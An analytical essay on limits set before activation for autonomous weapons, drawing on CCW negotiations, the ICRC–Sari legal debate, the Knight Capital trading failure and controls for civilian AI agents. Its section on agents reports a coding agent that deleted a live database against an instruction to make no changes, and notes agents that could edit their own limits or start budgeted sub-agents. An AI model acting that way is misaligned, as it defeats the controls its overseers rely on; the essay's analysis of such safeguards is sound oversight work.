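Suppose a drone searches a valley road for tanks. Twelve civilian vehicles use the road every hour, and the drone's software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 500 for a tank. If each mistake is independent of the others, the risk of a mistake depends on how many civilian vehicles the drone sees.

| Search time | Civilian vehicles seen | Chance of at least one false match |
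|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 6 | 1.2% |
| 2 hours | 24 | 4.7% |
| 6 hours | 72 | 13% |

A smaller area has a similar effect, because fewer vehicles pass through it. A time limit is more reliable than an area limit, because jamming can make a drone miscalculate its position but cannot easily stop its clock. A drone flying at 30 metres a second can travel at most 18 kilometres in 10 minutes, even if its navigation has failed.

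A cap on engagements does not prevent the first mistake. It matters most when mistakes are not independent, for example if the software identifies every lorry carrying long pipes as a tank. A drone with six missiles might then destroy six lorries, while a cap of one engagement would save five of them.

How well a limit on target types works depends on the categories chosen. In its August working paper, the ICRC objected that the text no longer restricted autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other things are lawful targets only because of their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. A weapon given its target list in the morning might hit the bus in the afternoon, when it is carrying civilians again, whereas a tank will almost certainly still be a military objective. Restricting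 weapons to such targets would not protect a family walking past the tank, so it reduces the need for later judgement but does not remove it.

### Changes to the mission and self-destruction

Limits are of little use if the weapon can relax them by itself. Human Rights Watch summarised one of the draft measures as an assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, but the measure ruled out only "significantly" modifying the parameters without a human. Acheson (2026) recorded in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that this wording worried some observers in January. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates on 3 September that the revised draft used "material" throughout because terms like "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous.

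The word "material" is probably not much clearer. Suppose a drone starts with a search area five kilometres on each side and lengthens each side by 5% whenever it finds nothing. No single change looks material, but after 20 of them the area has grown from 25 square kilometres to about 176. A workable rule would have to apply to the total change since a person last approved the limits.

The draft's deactivation clause called for a human to be able to deactivate the weapon "and/or" for the weapon to have mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A state could therefore comply without giving anyone the ability to stop the weapon. That makes sense for a weapon that flies beyond radio range, but the two are poor substitutes for each other. A person can respond to something nobody foresaw, such as a ceasefire or a column of refugees, while a self-destruct timer only goes off at a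 set time. If a drone with a two-hour timer finds the wrong target after 20 minutes, the timer won't prevent the attack.

Self-destruction is useful for weapons that would otherwise stay dangerous after serving their purpose, so the convention already requires it for some mines. Under the 1996 protocol, at least 90% of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. The mines must also have a back-up feature, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The autonomous weapons draft had no comparable numbers.

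The American directive sets no numerical limits on time or area either. It requires a weapon to stop or get further input if it cannot finish within the intended time and area, but the commander sets those limits and can authorise a drone to search a whole province for a day.

The report that states adopted on 4 September keeps part of the Geneva list. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told the preparatory meeting that the report specifies how people exercise control and human judgment, along with "relevant measures". Hours before the adoption, Türkiye stated its interpretation of a paragraph on mission parameters, so that measure was still in the text. But Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance, which suggests that the final version is less detailed than the drafts. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument, and they can return to the details, including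 numbers, during that time.

### Whether judgement at activation is enough

Limits set in advance raise the legal question of whether people can complete their duties before the weapon has found a target. The ICRC holds that they must, because only humans may determine whether an attack is lawful, and no human is involved when an autonomous weapon selects its targets. As Aurel Sari explains in an August 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, the ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that began at activation. The user must be satisfied at that moment that every possible strike will be lawful, throughout the area and period of operation. Strict limits could make such a judgement realistic. A commander might vouch for everything a weapon could hit in one hour on an empty stretch of sea, but not for everything it could hit in a week over a city.

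Sari thinks that this asks for something impossible. Under Additional Protocol I, attackers must take every feasible step to check that their targets are military objectives, and Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, divides this duty into four tasks:

- gathering information about the prospective target;
- assessing how reliable the information is;
- deciding whether a thing of that kind is a lawful target;
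- confirming that the object about to be hit is in fact such a thing, which Sari calls individuation.

Sari's main premise is that the duty concerns a particular object. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the vehicle in front of the sensor is one, rather than an ice-cream van. National practice supports this reading. Norway's military manual requires a planned attack to locate "the right person", and the American manual requires confirmation that the object of attack is the intended target.

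The attacker can complete all four tasks before launch when a person picks the target, but when the weapon picks it, nobody can confirm anything about the object until the weapon has found it. Sari concludes that the machine therefore has to carry out part of the duty after activation. The Harpy, for example, gathers the information, assesses the match and confirms the particular radar by itself. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, does more of this work because it recognises targets from visual features, which are only proxies for the legally relevant facts.

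Proportionality is even harder to judge in advance, because the expected civilian harm and the military advantage both depend on which target the weapon hits and who is nearby.

Sari also finds the ICRC inconsistent. The ICRC wants attackers to keep gathering and analysing information during an attack, as far as feasible. If the attack begins at activation and no person is involved afterwards, only the machine can do this. And if humans had to make every legal determination before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, because the target can be confirmed only afterwards. Yet the ICRC wants to prohibit only some of these weapons and restrict the rest.

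Suppose the drone in the valley finds a tank parked beside a farmhouse. Under Sari's analysis, the people responsible have three options and must choose one before launch. The drone can send a picture to an operator and wait for a decision, but this gives up the speed that made the army want an autonomous weapon, and it fails if the link is down. The drone can judge for itself whether the harm to the farmhouse would be excessive, but it is widely agreed that current systems cannot do this. Or it can break off whenever an attack would need a judgement it cannot make. This last option requires the least of the technology but sacrifices the most military advantage, because the drone would have to spare every tank next to a barn, even if the barn was empty.

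The best answer to Sari is that a commander can sometimes verify a whole set of targets without examining each one. If good intelligence establishes that every radar of a certain type within 20 kilometres belongs to the enemy's air defences and stands well away from houses, then any of them is a lawful target, and it does not matter which one the Harpy finds. The drone's matching is then part of how the weapon works, like the homing of a missile, and the drone has no legal decision to make. It may still mistake something else for a radar, but testers can measure how often that happens, and a commander can take the error rate into account beforehand, as with an inaccurate gun. On this view, the ICRC's position permits autonomous weapons where people can vouch for everything the weapon might attack.

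This answer works only while the set stays as the commander knew it. An ally may capture one of the radars, or refugees may camp beside another. Sari cites a 2021 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that left open how long an assessment remains valid after activation, and Ireland warned in Geneva that such assessments degrade over time. Attackers must also call off an attack that turns out to be a mistake, and no judgement made at activation can fulfil that duty. So the ICRC's approach is sound for short missions against distinctive equipment with few civilians around, and Sari observes that existing systems have mostly operated in such conditions. In other conditions, Sari is right that something has to keep checking after launch.

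In practice the two positions are closer than they look, because breaking off is also a limit that people set in advance. They differ most over weapons that do more of the checking. Sari would let a machine take over part of the verification if its operator can anticipate how it will perform and account afterwards for what it did. Sari based that threshold on the draft's requirements that a weapon's critical functions be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but Human Rights Watch reports that the final text dropped all four. According to the chair, the adopted elements still require that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. That condition is weaker because an operator can meet it by understanding that a weapon is unreliable.

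### Knight Capital

Stock markets had to control software that acts faster than people long before armies had to control drone swarms. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, described what happened in a 2013 order.

A technician at Knight missed one of the eight servers that needed new trading code. When the market opened, customer orders on that server triggered a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. From 212 customer orders, Knight's system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, leaving the firm with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have.

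Knight's staff could intervene throughout. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent them 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody had designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made the old function run on those servers too. They had 45 minutes and full access to the machines, but did not understand what was wrong, and their intervention increased the damage.

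An enforced limit would have worked much better. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The firm's main monitoring tool relied on people watching a screen and did not display the limits. The final positions came to $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million for each second of the 45 minutes. If they grew at an even rate, the account passed its limit in less than a second. If the limit had blocked further orders, and losses had been proportional to the positions, Knight would have lost around $140,000.

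American rules already required such a control. Since 2011, brokers with direct access to a market have had to block orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, in the first case under that rule.

The European Union has also required a *kill function* since 2018. Firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once, on every exchange. They also need automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and alerts within five seconds of a problem. In the terms used for weapons, the kill function is a power to halt. It cancels waiting orders but does not reverse trades, so a trader who took one minute to use it would already have lost about $10 million at Knight's average rate.

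Exchanges also have their own limits, which apply to everyone. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% in a day, trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% the market closes until the next day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020. These halts give people time to think, but they depend on prices, not on what any one firm is doing. In 2012, a separate rule paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The rule did not apply in the first 15 minutes of the day, and few of the stocks Knight was trading triggered it. Halts can also confuse traders. On 24 August 2015, almost 1,300 pauses in individual stocks and funds made it harder to work out what the funds were worth.

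### What carries over to weapons

Knight's experience supports limits over supervision in one respect, because a limit can stop a system even when nobody knows what has gone wrong. This applies directly to weapons. The Patriot crews of 2003 could also stop their systems but had a false picture of the situation. A rule that no battery could fire at anything outside a narrow band of speeds and heights might not have required them to understand what was happening.

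Designers have to keep the limit separate from the part that may fail. If a drone's faulty software also counts its attacks, it may miscount them, so a separate device should count them and cut power to the weapons when the limit is reached. Designers also have to limit the total. Some of Knight's trading groups had limits, but no automatic control covered the whole firm's exposure. Similarly, a cap of two engagements per drone allows a swarm of 100 drones to carry out 200 engagements.

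A financial exchange can halt both buyers and sellers, but an army that halts its own weapons is still under fire. Opponents also adapt to limits. If a ship's gun may engage only ten targets before somebody resets it, an attacker can send ten cheap decoys and then a missile. Caps on engagements are therefore much better suited to weapons that search for targets than to weapons that protect a crew.

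A trading system can also track its losses to the dollar as they build up, but a weapon has no reliable measure of the civilians it has harmed. A commander therefore has to limit things that are only loosely related to harm, such as minutes and square kilometres. A trading limit can also allow small mistakes. Knight could easily have absorbed a loss of $140,000, but a weapon that stops after its first wrong engagement may already have destroyed an airliner.

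### Limits for AI agents

In most of these respects, civilian agents are more like trading systems than weapons. Their actions usually leave records, they face opponents less often, and stopping them seldom puts a life at risk. Developers and the organisations that use agents can set four main kinds of limit.

**Permissions** determine which files, accounts and tools an agent can reach, regardless of its instructions. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database. He had told the agent to make no changes, but its permissions still allowed it to delete the data. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which limits what an agent can destroy even if it ignores or misunderstands an order.

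**Caps** restrict how much an agent can spend or change before a person looks at the result. In the billing example from the previous section, the supervisor stopped the agent after it had moved 5,000 customers. If the agent had been allowed to move only 50 before somebody compared their bills, at most 50 would have paid twice. But the pause has to be long enough for the mistake to appear. If the old system collects payments once a month, somebody checking after an hour would find nothing wrong, and the company would move the other 11,950. Caps also need to cover the whole task, since an agent with a budget of $200 a day could otherwise start 100 more agents with budgets of their own.

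**Approval before irreversible steps** saves a supervisor's attention for the actions that matter most. The 200-step task from the previous section had an average of 1.6 irreversible actions. A supervisor who spent ten minutes on each would need an average of 16 minutes, about half the time it takes to glance at every step. But something has to recognise the irreversible steps, and if the agent does this, its misunderstandings affect the safeguard too. A fixed list of actions that need approval, such as sending money, deleting data or emailing outsiders, is cruder but independent of the agent. Neither method would catch the billing mistake, which came from the order of steps that were each harmless.

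**Safe defaults** determine what happens when an agent loses contact with the people responsible for it. One approach is to grant permissions that expire, say, every 15 minutes unless a supervisor or a monitoring program renews them, much as a train brakes when the driver lets go of the handle. Stopping at once may itself do harm, such as leaving a customer in neither the old billing system nor the new one, so the better default is often to finish the current unit of work and start no more. Databases have long used a similar method, grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. A safe default is harder to choose for a drone, because crashing, circling and flying home can each endanger somebody.

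These limits work only if the agent cannot change them. An agent that can edit its own settings, or get another program to act for it, is like the drone that enlarges its own search area.

### Thresholds based on speed, scale and reversibility

If limits set in advance can replace so much human intervention, regulators could also use them to decide which systems need special rules, instead of asking whether a human can intervene. A speed threshold would cover systems that act faster than people can respond. A scale threshold would cover systems that take many actions, or affect many people, for each human decision. A reversibility threshold would cover actions that nobody can undo. The table compares the errors of each threshold with those of the need test and the override test.

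| Test for special rules | What it would cover needlessly | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Acts faster than people can respond | A car's airbag | A Harpy that searches for hours |
| Takes many actions per human decision | A payroll program that pays 50,000 people correctly | A drone that kills one officer in a crowded market |
| Does things nobody can undo | A soldier's rifle | Trades like Knight's, each of which a trader could offset with another |
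| Needs no human act after activation | A robot vacuum cleaner | A targeting program whose reviewer approves everything |
| Nobody can stop it after activation | A missile without a link, fired at a chosen warship | A gun whose crew can press stop only after the first burst |

Speed is the weakest general threshold of the three, because it matters only relative to the intervention window. The airbag has to be fast, and the Harpy is dangerous partly because it is slow enough to meet circumstances its users did not foresee. A speed threshold is still useful for deciding when an army may not count a supervisor as a safeguard.

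Unlike the need test, a test based on scale would distinguish a gun that fires at one missile from software that directs 40 drones for three weeks. It would also cover decision-support systems that propose hundreds of lawful targets a week, whoever approves them. But somebody would have to choose a threshold and a unit. If the threshold is ten engagements per activation, an army can reactivate the system after every nine, and if the unit is one weapon, it can buy more weapons. The threshold would also miss single strikes, where a mistake can kill hundreds of people.

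Reversibility is almost useless for classifying weapons, since nearly all of them do permanent damage, and it would put a rifle in the same class as an autonomous drone. It suits civilian agents much better, because most of their actions can be undone, and a person's approval is worth the delay for the exceptions. Even then, whether an action can be undone may depend on how soon somebody notices the mistake. For example, a bank can often recall a mistaken transfer until the recipient moves the money, which may happen within an hour.
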